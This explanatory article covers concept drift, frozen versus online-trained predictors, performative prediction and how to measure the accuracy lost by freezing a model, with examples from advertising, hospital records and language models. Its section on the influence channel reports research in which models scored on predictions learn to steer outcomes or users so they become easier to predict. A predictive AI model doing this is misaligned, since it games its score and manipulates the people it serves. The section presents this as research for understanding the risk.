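# Concept drift and the pressure to train deployed predictors online

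## What freezing a predictor means and how outcomes reach its training

Concept drift is change over time in the process that produces a model's data. A model trained on last year's borrowers, shoppers or patients keeps applying last year's patterns, so its forecasts get worse as those patterns change. The obvious remedy is to retrain it on newer data, but people react to forecasts, so some of that data carries the effects of the model's earlier outputs. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces this concern back almost a century, to work on economic forecasting.

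A predictor is a model that outputs a forecast or a probability, which people judge by what then happens. For example, a weather app may give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and people judge that forecast by whether it rains.

One dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast, so judging probabilities takes a score averaged over many cases. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the usual one while working at the US Weather Bureau. Take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the result and average over all cases. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever the weather. If an event happens at rate r and the forecaster gives it probability p every time, the average Brier score works out as

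(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

Here (p − r)² is the forecaster's error. It is zero when p equals r, so the score rewards honest probabilities. The remaining term, r(1 − r), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when r is one half and zero when the event always or never happens. A rain forecaster cannot change r(1 − r), because the forecast does not affect the rain. When people act on a forecast, however, the forecaster can sometimes change r(1 − r), and this causes most of the problems with training on fresh outcomes.

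### Frozen, batch-retrained and online predictors

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into a forecast. A predictor is frozen if its weights no longer change after deployment, even when it receives new information. Google's *Production ML systems*, a teaching page for engineers, describes a model trained once, on data from July and August, to estimate how likely users are to buy flowers. It works for several months and then fails badly around Valentine's Day.

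The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a "locked", or frozen, algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. A frozen predictor that reads this morning's stock levels can still give a different forecast from yesterday's because the stock levels have changed, but its rule for turning stock levels into a forecast stays the same.

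Batch retraining means training a new version of a model at intervals on accumulated data, then deploying it as a fixed model. For example, a bank might rebuild its credit model every January from recent loans and leave it unchanged until the next January. The FDA divides the process of changing an algorithm into "learning", when training determines how the algorithm will change, and "updating", when the new version goes into use. Batch retraining leaves time between the two to test the new version.

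In online training, the developer updates the deployed model's weights continually, or at very short intervals, on the outcomes that follow its outputs. For example, a video site might predict how long each visitor will watch a clip and adjust its model every few minutes as visitors finish clips or give up on them. Google calls both this and frequent retraining "dynamic training", which is reasonable from an engineer's point of view but blurs a difference that matters for safety. A developer who retrains in batches has a chance to catch a bad model before releasing it, and online training leaves much less time for that. Google's page recommends monitoring dynamic training jobs continuously and being able to roll a model back to an earlier snapshot.

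### What counts as drift

Drift is any change over time in the process that produces the cases and outcomes a predictor faces. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, defines it as a change in the joint probability of the inputs X and the outcome y, and then splits that probability in two:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) is how often each kind of case turns up. P(y | X) is how often the outcome follows in each kind of case. Either or both can change. An ageing population changes which patients arrive at a hospital, which is a change in P(X). A new treatment changes what happens to patients with the same symptoms as before, which is a change in P(y | X). Some writers use "concept drift" only for a change in P(y | X), which causes confusion. Language models add a third problem, stale knowledge, which means they lack facts that arose after their training data ended.

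Concept drift includes changes that repeat every year. The flower model failed on Valentine's Day because its training data covered only two months of summer, even though buyers in February behave as they did the February before. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of drift reoccurring. A developer could have prevented the failure by training on a full year of old data, without any new data.

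Drift can also come from outside a predictor or from the predictor itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The algorithm didn't cause the snow, so this is outside drift. The paper's second example is a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and avoid the collisions, so the system changes its own data. This drift is self-caused and, in this case, welcome. Gower-Winter and colleagues call the two kinds "intrinsic" and "performative" drift, while other authors prefer "exogenous" and "endogenous".

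### The argument for worry, in four steps

The case that keeping a predictor current is risky, and not merely laborious, goes like this.

1. The world changes.
2. A frozen predictor therefore falls behind.
3. Its developer trains it on recent outcomes to catch up.
4. Earlier predictions shaped some of those outcomes.

If all four hold, training meant to track the world also responds to the predictor's own effect on the world and may come to reward having such an effect.

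Regulators already expect deployed models to get worse over time. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, an April 2026 draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, names data drift as a cause of worsening performance in medical devices. A research-project page from the FDA goes further and treats it as established that machine-learning algorithms decay as clinical practice shifts, new diseases appear and patients change. Neither document gives a figure for the loss, so they don't show whether a particular predictor will lose a little or a lot.

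Developers are widely known to respond to drift by retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the study of predictions that change their own outcomes, describes retraining as the routine answer to shifting data, whatever the cause. A developer who sees a model's scores drop can therefore retrain it without asking whether the model helped cause the drop.

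How often predictions shape outcomes depends heavily on the field. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it estimates a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of this literature by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), describes two hospital cases. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably return can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. Sometimes people make predictions in order to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), discusses US school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating so that schools can help those with a low one. Fybish and Susnjak mention weather as a field where such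 feedback loops are less common. So the argument can fail at the last step if predictions have little influence on outcomes. It can also fail earlier, if fresh information in the inputs is enough to keep a frozen predictor accurate and nobody needs to retrain it.

### Shortages in shops

In an invented example, a service forecasts product shortages in shops from one warning sign, such as a supplier's late delivery. During the year its training data came from, the service published no forecasts, and a shortage followed the warning sign in 30% of cases. The service learned to answer 0.30, and its developer froze it.

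In the next year supply chains are worse. If the service published nothing, a shortage would follow the warning sign in 45% of cases. But now it does publish, and some people who read that a product may run out go and buy extra. Publishing a forecast p adds 0.2 × p to the rate of shortages:

rate of shortages = 0.45 + 0.2p

The frozen predictor publishes a forecast of 30%. Stockpiling in response to it adds 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, which brings the actual rate to 51%. Of the 21-point gap, 15 points are outside drift, because they would have appeared even if the service had published nothing. The forecast caused the other 6 points.

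This formula has the same form as Hardt's general formula, in which the expected outcome is a part that does not depend on the model plus a coefficient times the deployed prediction. In his example, the outcome is the time a visitor spends on a video. The model-independent part might be the video's quality, and the coefficient arises because the platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time. Hardt also lets the model-independent part vary over time, as it does here, from 0.30 to 0.45.

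The coefficient can also be negative. Suppose that shopkeepers read the forecasts and order early, so that publishing p *lowers* the rate by 0.5 × p. Publishing the frozen forecast of 0.30 then lowers the rate from 45% to exactly 30%, and the forecast's error is zero. The underlying rate has risen by half, but the accuracy record doesn't show the change, which is a problem for anyone who relies on that record to decide when a model is out of date. The stockpiling case has a milder version of the same problem. A service that publishes every forecast observes the 51% but can't directly observe the 45%, so it can't split the error into 15 and 6 points unless it knows the formula or finds a way to estimate it.

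The year's records have 51 shortages for every 100 warning signs, so when the developer retrains, the new version forecasts 0.51. That was accurate while the service published 0.30, but once it publishes 0.51, stockpiling adds 10.2 points to the underlying 45% and the rate becomes 55.2%. Retraining again gives 0.552, which brings the rate to about 56%, and further rounds converge on 0.5625, which is 0.45 divided by 0.8. At that value the published forecast matches the resulting rate, so retraining changes nothing. Such a model is a stable point, or "performatively stable" in the terminology of Perdomo and colleagues. Its forecast is more than 11 points above the rate that would hold if the service published no forecast.

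### The influence channel

The influence channel is the path from a prediction, through its effect on the outcome, back into the signal that trains or selects the predictor. In the shortage case, publishing the 0.30 prediction causes stockpiling, which causes six extra shortages per hundred warnings, and training on the records of those shortages affects the next version's weights.

A prediction's effect on events begins to shape later predictions when someone trains on the outcomes or uses a score computed from them to decide which version to keep. Suppose the service publishes its forecasts and people stockpile, but nobody records which products ran out. The shoppers are worse off, but the weights don't change because no training signal reflects the stockpiling. The weights also stay the same if the service records the outcomes but only computes a Brier score for its annual report. A prediction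 that moves events may therefore harm people well before its outcome is scored and fed back, though it does no harm to training until then.

Two different things can come back along the channel. One is a shifted target. The retrained service learned 0.51 where an uninfluenced record would have taught it 0.45, but nothing in that process favoured stockpiling. An ordinary training update takes the recorded outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If a shortage happened, the update raises the forecast without rewarding it for having contributed to the shortage.

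The other is a reward for influence, which appears when the process compares forecasts, or whole models, by the scores they get after each has had its effect. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can do well by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two mechanisms learning and steering. In the Brier formula, learning shrinks (p − r)² and steering shrinks r(1 − r). For example, once shortages follow more than half of all warnings, anything that makes them more common also makes them easier to forecast.

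Whether a training process picks up that reward depends on details that a developer could easily overlook. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there. In their small test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best estimate of each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Ordinary training by small corrections ignored this trick. When they added an outer loop that trains several copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, the model often learned to use the trick, although the measure of performance was the same. The test shows that selection between models can lead them to exploit an incentive even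 when each model's own training ignores it. It doesn't show how often real systems go wrong, because the environment is artificial and was designed to contain the trick.

Krueger and colleagues describe offline training, on data gathered beforehand, as a common but potentially brittle way to hide such incentives, and they name online learning as a setting where the incentive often remains. The service can also withhold some forecasts, recording and scoring them but showing them to nobody until the outcome is known, so that they can't affect it. Nobody stockpiles because of a number they haven't seen, so products with withheld forecasts would run short at the plain rate of 45%. If the service trained on those products alone, it would learn to predict 0.45. If it then published 0.45, stockpiling would raise the shortage rate to 54%.

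## How to measure the accuracy lost by freezing

A frozen predictor's score can get worse because its weights are out of date or because the cases have become harder to predict. Retraining fixes only out-of-date weights, so a developer deciding whether to retrain needs to know how much of the decline they cause. The increase in loss caused by freezing is the frozen version's loss minus an up-to-date version's loss on the same cases at the same date.

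Suppose a service freezes a model in January, when its Brier score is 0.18, and by July the score has risen to 0.21. The developer also trains a fresh version on data up to the end of June, and that version scores 0.20 on the July cases. Freezing therefore accounts for 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01 of the 0.03 rise. The other 0.02 comes from harder cases, and retraining would not have removed it.

A model's Brier score can worsen because the cases got harder, since the score includes the term r(1 − r), where r is how often the event happens. If r rises from 24% in January to 28% in July, the term rises from about 0.18 to about 0.20. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a paper on scoring AI forecasters, call this term uncertainty and treat it as a property of the questions. Cases can also get easier, which hides the accuracy lost by freezing. If the frozen model's score had improved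 since January to 0.17 in July, while the fresh model scored 0.14, freezing would still have made the July score 0.03 worse.

The measured loss depends heavily on the comparison used. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to tell whether a US politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. A version trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43 points. A version trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the same 2020 tweets, so the gap between the two models was 29.6 points, about two thirds of the apparent fall. *TimeLMs* (2022), a study of language models trained on successive quarters of Twitter data, reports losses of up to 13.68%. It compares each model with its own score at its training date, so that figure also includes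 the effect of any change in how hard the tweets were.

### Running a backtest

A developer can use a backtest to measure the accuracy lost by freezing a model. A backtest scores a model on past events using only information available before they happened.

1. Choose several freeze dates, such as the end of each quarter over three years. Record when each forecast was due and when its outcome became available.
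2. For each freeze date, train a version on the outcomes available by then, using the same method each time.
3. Test every version on every later period. This gives a grid with a row for each version and a column for each test period.
4. Within each column, take an older version's loss on each case, subtract the loss of the newest version that could have existed at the time, and average the differences.
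5. Average the results for versions of the same age, to get a curve of cost against months since freezing.

In step 2, outcomes often arrive late. If it takes three months to learn whether a borrower has missed payments, a version refreshed in July can only learn from loans made up to April, and the backtest should apply the same delay. It should also use the inputs as they were recorded at the time, because people revise old records. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

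Luu and colleagues give every version the same amount of training data, so that only the date of the data varies. Developers would usually keep the old data and add the new, which Luu and colleagues expect to work better. A developer should therefore build the fresh version the way they would in practice. They can also use the same grid to compare updating policies. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares a model that is never updated with three updating policies over the same nine yearly windows, from 2010 to 2018.

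Comparing a frozen model with a weak fresh one understates the accuracy lost by freezing. To avoid this, *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models trained on successive months of web text, subtracts the same reference model's score from every model's score on each test month.

Seasons can also distort the curve. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) trained 58 copies of a small model, each on one month of text from 2012–2016, and tested each copy on every month. Copies tended to do better on text from the calendar month they were trained on, even in other years. A model trained on January text may therefore look worse in July than it will the following January, and a single six-month comparison can't separate the effect of the season from the effect of the model's age.

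Finally, a backtest uses outcomes that occurred after people saw the deployed version's forecasts. In the shortage example, the retrained version looks perfectly accurate on the records it learned from, but publishing its forecast would have raised the shortage rate, which the backtest can't show. When people react to forecasts, a backtest therefore measures the accuracy lost by freezing only for outcomes that the deployed version helped to produce.

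### The temporal degradation score

Luu and colleagues summarise such a grid in one number. Let S(t′ → t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, where higher is better. They define

D(t′ → t) = −(S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The sign term is −1 if the training data came before the test period and +1 if it came after. The temporal degradation score for test period t is the slope of a straight line fitted to D against the training period t′, and the final score is the average of these slopes over all test periods.

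For example, suppose models trained on data from 2018, 2019 and 2020 score 70, 76 and 80 on a 2020 test set. D is −10 for the 2018 model, −4 for the 2019 model and 0 for the 2020 model. The best-fitting line through these points rises by 5 a year, so a model loses about 5 points for each year of age. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the formula has no minus sign at the front.

The score needs the sign term because models trained *after* the test period also do worse on it. Without the sign term, D would be positive on both sides of the test date and a straight line would fit badly. But including those later models makes the score a poor match for a decision about freezing, because a deployed model is always trained before the period in which it is used. A developer should therefore fit the line only to models trained before or during the test period. A straight line also hides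 sudden breaks, although Luu and colleagues found that most declines were close to linear. Their scores ranged from 0.26 to 7.72 points per period across eight tasks, all of them text tasks rather than forecasts.

### Wrong cutoffs and leaked outcomes

A developer who trains a credit model knows when its training data ended, but one who builds on someone else's language model usually has only the provider's stated cutoff, which can be earlier or later than the real one. Paleka and colleagues tested a GPT-4o model from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. The researchers note that it may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

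*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ends in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024. A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different sources. *Dated Data* (2024) traces this partly to how developers remove duplicate documents and partly to web crawls whose contents don't match the crawl date.

If a model's real training cutoff is later than the stated one, some test events were in its training data, and the measured loss from freezing is too small. If the real cutoff is earlier, the measured loss is too large for the model's stated age. For example, six months after its stated cutoff, GPT-OSS-120B would really be about 16 months out of date. Plotting accuracy by month can reveal the error, because accuracy drops at the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's release date as a safe upper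 limit on its cutoff, provided that nobody adds later news to its system prompt.

Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a developer uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one published question set and at least 10% of another. They propose keeping only questions whose answer would be known by now, whatever it turned out to be.

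Search is a bigger problem. Many forecasting systems look up news, and in a backtest the developer asks the search engine for pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 questions and found important later information for 71% of them and the answer itself for 41%. The average Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with badly leaking ones, a difference 14 times the accuracy lost by freezing in the January-to-July example. When the frozen and updated versions can both look up the answer, both score well and the difference between them shrinks towards zero, so these leaks will usually make the loss from freezing look smaller than it is.

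*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) searches a fixed archive, which is safer than filtering live results. Developers who use filters should check what still gets through. *ForecastGym* (2026) reruns its searches after the questions settle and has a language model that knows the outcome mark any result containing later information, whatever date the page shows. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 filtered results and found leaks in 137 (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that had passed, though this doesn't rule out leaks among the rest.

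### Language models that remember the outcome

Training a large language model for every freeze date is expensive, but instructing a current model to answer as if it were 2021 doesn't work as a substitute. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that such instructions fail because language models can't reliably identify which of their facts are from after the given date. If the "2021" model still uses facts from 2022, the accuracy lost by freezing will look close to zero.

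Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured this memory directly. They gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first estimate of that quarter's US economic growth was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives 0.5, and seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83.

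But models that could not have known most of the answers reached 0.64, apparently because some eras had more strong quarters than others, so a score of 0.66 is weak evidence of memory. The right baseline is a model whose training ended before the event, tested on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models still showed memory when compared with that baseline. Arunkumar and colleagues could make this comparison because other researchers had trained a family of small models, with a separate version for data ending on 31 December of each year from 1999 to 2024. A backtest of freezing needs the same kind of model family.

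### Changes in how questions are written

Many benchmarks use a language model to write questions from news articles. These questions can contain clues that let a model pick the right answer without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model, with no access to news, on the four-option questions from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which tracks how models' accuracy changes over time. The small model was right up to 80% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When they generated new questions with a newer model and better prompts, the figure was 55%. So a benchmark that changed its question writer between January and July could show a large fall in accuracy even if the world had not changed.

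Testing a model trained before both periods is a good check, because a change in its score means the questions have changed. *FinCutBench* (2026) asks 200 financial questions for each of 45 months, always with the same mix of sources, and uses four older models as controls. Between the first and last four months of the test window, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 46.8 points of accuracy and the controls lost 3.3. Harder questions therefore explain little of the fall. The benchmark tests knowledge of financial facts, however, and a forecaster might lose much less.

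If two versions answered different questions, a developer can adjust their scores for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the method that ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, used until March 2026. It subtracts each question's estimated difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question, then adds back the average difficulty. If the average difficulty is 0.18, a score of 0.21 on a question of difficulty 0.25 becomes 0.14. The adjustment depends on good difficulty estimates, so giving both versions the same questions is better when possible.

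### Too few cases

A cost of 0.01 is small next to the luck in individual outcomes. Because both versions forecast the same cases, the developer can work with the difference in their losses on each case, which varies much less than the losses themselves. The number of independent cases needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") at the usual 5% significance level. If the two versions mostly agree and s is 0.05, then detecting a cost of 0.01 takes 196 cases. If s is 0.13, it takes about 1,300. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get a similar answer for AI forecasters competing with market prices, with about 350 resolved questions for an edge of 0.02 and four times as many for 0.01.

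Off-the-shelf sample-size calculators can mislead here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tried five on a paired comparison, and applying a common correction for pairing to the output of three of them gave half the required sample size.

The formula assumes independent cases, but forecasts made in the same period are rarely independent. One port strike could cause a hundred shortages, and the 2024 US election affected many of the political and economic questions that followed it. A developer should use several separate test periods with different freeze dates, and resample whole periods rather than single cases when estimating uncertainty. This is getting harder for language models because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and new models arrive sooner, which leaves fewer months of usable questions.

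Arunkumar and colleagues show that a respectable-looking sample can have little statistical power. They had 150 monthly forecasts of US growth, but these covered only 50 quarters. They tested whether models that might remember the outcome forecast better than a model that couldn't, which poses the same statistical problem as measuring the accuracy lost by freezing, though it is a different question. The smallest improvement they could detect with 80% power was between 8.8% and 13.1% of the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Their estimates ran from −0.9% to +3.4%, and leaving out 2021 made all of them negative. They recommend that studies of this kind report the smallest detectable effect, so that readers don't mistake a weak test for evidence of no difference. On the same square-root scale, the 0.01 loss from freezing in the January-to-July example is about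 2.4%, which a sample like theirs would probably miss.

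## How much accuracy freezing costs in different fields

A frozen ad model can lose measurable accuracy within an hour, while a hospital model may take years to lose a similar amount. But researchers measure the loss differently from field to field, and some published figures don't compare a frozen model with a freshly trained one.

### Advertising and recommendations

Video sites and ad networks use models that predict how likely a person is to click on each video or ad. Most of these models' weights are in embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for every user and item. A video uploaded this morning has no trained row in a model frozen last night, and the rows for users reflect what they clicked on before the freeze. Frozen models of this kind are therefore likely to lose accuracy quickly.

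In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to train such models online. To test this, they trained a model on the first five days of a seven-day set of ad clicks published by the advertising company Criteo, then replayed the last two days in order. One version stayed frozen, while the others predicted each new slice of data and then trained on it, in slices of roughly five hours, one hour or half an hour. They scored each version by AUC, scaled so that guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100.

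The frozen version scored 79.43. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66, every hour to 79.78 and every half hour to 79.80. Over the two days, the frozen version scored 0.37 points lower than the one updated every half hour. Updating every five hours closed more than half of that gap, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points.

Liu and colleagues also ran a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, comparing an online-trained version with a batch-trained one. The online version's AUC was between 14.0% and 18.1% higher on each of seven days. They don't define the percentage. A relative increase in AUC that large is hard to believe, since a 16% rise from 79.4 would take a model to about 92. If they mean 16% of the AUC above 50, the level of random guessing, the gain is nearly 5 points, still more than ten times the loss in the replay. They also don't give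 the age of the batch-trained version, so it's unclear how long a freeze these figures describe.

A live test also breaks the rule of scoring both versions on the same cases. Each version chooses which ads to show, and its AUC depends on whether people click on those ads. The online version may have predicted clicks better, or it may have shown ads whose clicks were easier to predict, and we can't tell which from the AUC alone.

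*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that received no updates for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. The frozen model's AUC was 1.29% lower on production data from ByteDance, 2.24% lower on Criteo click data and 0.19% lower on data from the ad firm Avazu.

The Criteo result is odd because Liu and colleagues used the same clicks and found a loss of about 0.5% over two days, while the newer study found a loss almost five times as large after one hour. The starting points may explain some of the difference. Yu and colleagues began each round from a "Day-1 checkpoint", which had probably seen much less data than a model trained on five days. A lightly trained model improves when it sees more data of any age, so some of the benefit of updating may have come from the amount of new data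 rather than its recency. A developer can separate the two effects by training another copy on the same amount of extra old data. Both studies also come partly or wholly from ByteDance and present a system for frequent updating, so independent figures would be useful.

Only a small part of each model seems to age within minutes. Yu and colleagues found that sending the live model the largest 5% of the changes cut the loss on ByteDance's data from 1.29% to 0.07%. Liu and colleagues update the rows for individual users and items every minute or so but the rest of the network only once a day, and saw no obvious loss. This suggests that the rows for users and items go out of date quickly, while the general rules for combining them last at least a day.

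Fresh inputs don't fully make up for old weights in advertising. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, kept an ad model's weights fixed while refreshing the click histories it read. Its advantage shrank by about 0.05 points a day, so they fine-tune it daily. If that rate continued, the model's 0.81% lead over the production system in offline tests would last just over two weeks. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, studied a similar system at Yandex, a Russian search company. Six-month-old weights reduced the model's gain by 3.40 points, far more than out-of-date summaries of users' past activity did.

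### Hospital records

Hospitals can't measure model ageing by the hour, because many of the outcomes they predict take months or years to appear. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within a year of a hospital visit. They used records from 2005 onwards for patients with a mental-health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital group, and built a separate model for each year from 2010 to 2020.

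Their measure is close to the cost of freezing as defined earlier. For a model that is Δ years old, they compute

A(Δ) = average over years t of (AUC(t) − AUC(t − Δ)) ÷ (AUC(t) − 0.5)

AUC(t) is the score of a model trained in year t and tested on that year's patients. AUC(t − Δ) is the score of a model trained Δ years earlier and tested on the same year's patients. AUC runs from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The formula divides the lost AUC by the amount by which the fresh model's AUC exceeds 0.5. For example, if the fresh model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.785, the loss is 0.015 out of 0.30, or 5%.

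The simplest method tested, a logistic regression trained on all patients up to the freeze year, lost 5.14% after two years and 12.1% after eight. Its average AUC when fresh was 0.800, which is 0.300 above chance, so those losses come to roughly 0.015 and 0.036 of AUC. A model trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% after eight years.

Xiong and colleagues also designed a method, ADAPT, to make a model last longer without retraining.

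1. Fit a separate model to each past year and one to the current year.
2. Treat every weighted mixture of these models as a possible future, and discard the mixtures that predict current patients badly.
3. Choose the model that does best in the worst of the remaining futures.

ADAPT lost 2.57% after two years and 7.65% after eight. It scored higher than the plain method when fresh (0.815 against 0.800), so patients in the first year didn't get worse predictions in exchange for the durability. But the method assumes that the future will look like some mixture of the past. Xiong and colleagues accept that a truly new event, such as another pandemic, would need a different approach.

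A rival method, maximin, lost only 5.16% after eight years, but mainly because it was poor to begin with. When freshly trained, it scored 0.721 in its worst year, against 0.833 for ADAPT. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, so the percentage lost is hard to interpret without the starting score.

Averages can also hide sudden breaks. When Xiong and colleagues tested the plain method on patients from 2020, a version trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.888 and one trained on data up to 2015 scored 0.824. By the same measure, that is a loss of about 16% in four years, more than the average loss over eight. The researchers place a change around 2016, and US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes at about that time. Some of the loss may therefore have come from changes in how doctors recorded illnesses, even if the patients had changed little.

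AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the model's probabilities become inaccurate, which matters a lot in hospitals. If every patient's risk doubles after the freeze, the frozen model still ranks patients as well as before and its AUC doesn't change, but its probabilities are now half what they should be. A clinic that phones everyone with a predicted risk above 5% would miss patients whose real risk is 8%, because the model would put them at 4%.

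The suicide study would be especially unlikely to detect this. To save computation and balance the data, it included 20 patients without an attempt for every patient with one. That fixes the share of attempts at 1 in 21, whatever happened to the real rate. To check whether a model's probabilities have drifted, researchers need to keep the real rate in their test data and use a score such as the Brier score instead of AUC.

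### Language models

The best comparison for language models comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained a separate small model, with 411 million weights, on web text from each year in three large collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Then they tested every model on every year. To score a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they used

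excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. L(t, t) is the error of a model trained on the test year itself.

In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It also depended on direction, and a model trained on 2015 text and tested on 2020 text would typically do worse than one trained on 2020 and tested on 2015. A likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about the events of 2020. A deployed model always works in the harder direction, from earlier text to later text. Thomas and colleagues plot these losses without giving numbers, so their results are good evidence of the pattern but not of its size.

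Some of the pattern also comes from how the text was collected. The mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017, when the web crawl behind all three collections widened its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A model trained on 2016 text might do badly on 2017 text partly because the crawler had started visiting other sites.

For a more practical task, Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name the type of flaw from descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Training on labelled examples from the most recent year alone gave an accuracy 2.63 percentage points higher in the following year than training on the same number sampled from all earlier years. This measures the benefit of recent examples when the number of examples is fixed, and the accuracy lost by freezing a model could be larger or smaller.

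More recent training text doesn't always give better results, however. When the researchers gave models a small amount of extra training, the most recent year's text was the best choice for the following year in every case with medical abstracts, but in only 12 of 18 cases with scientific papers from arXiv.

Forecasting questions are the closest test of how much accuracy a language model used as a predictor would lose if it were frozen. An early attempt, *Is Your LLM Outdated?* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), introduced FreshBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about future events, such as the range of the US president's approval rating on a given date. They compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed before its release with its accuracy on later ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62% to 39%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 23% in July and August 2024.

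These drops overstate the accuracy lost by freezing a model. A model may have read the answers to questions that closed before its release, so its earlier score partly measures memory. The later questions are also different, and nearly all the newest models did badly in July and August 2024, which suggests that many questions from those months were hard.

The timing of the drops supports this reading. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 scored 66% before its release and 45% in the first two months after. Over the next eight months it scored 39%, 36%, 47% and 43%. The largest drop came at about the point where the model could no longer have seen the answers, and the score then moved up and down. If the model had been ageing steadily, the score should have kept falling.

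FreshBench also allows a rough comparison of models on the same questions. In July and August 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 36%, the November 2023 version 43%, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, 39%. The oldest model was 3 points behind the newest, although GPT-4o's score had apparently fallen by 23 points. The models differ in more than their training dates, so the 3-point gap isn't a clean measure of freezing either.

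Thomas and colleagues found that a frozen model's scores can even improve on later material. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and on matching scientific papers to the work they cite. Both versions did better on later news and worse on later papers. All the news was several years old when OpenAI released these models, so the improvement comes from some years being easier than others, not from the news being fresh.

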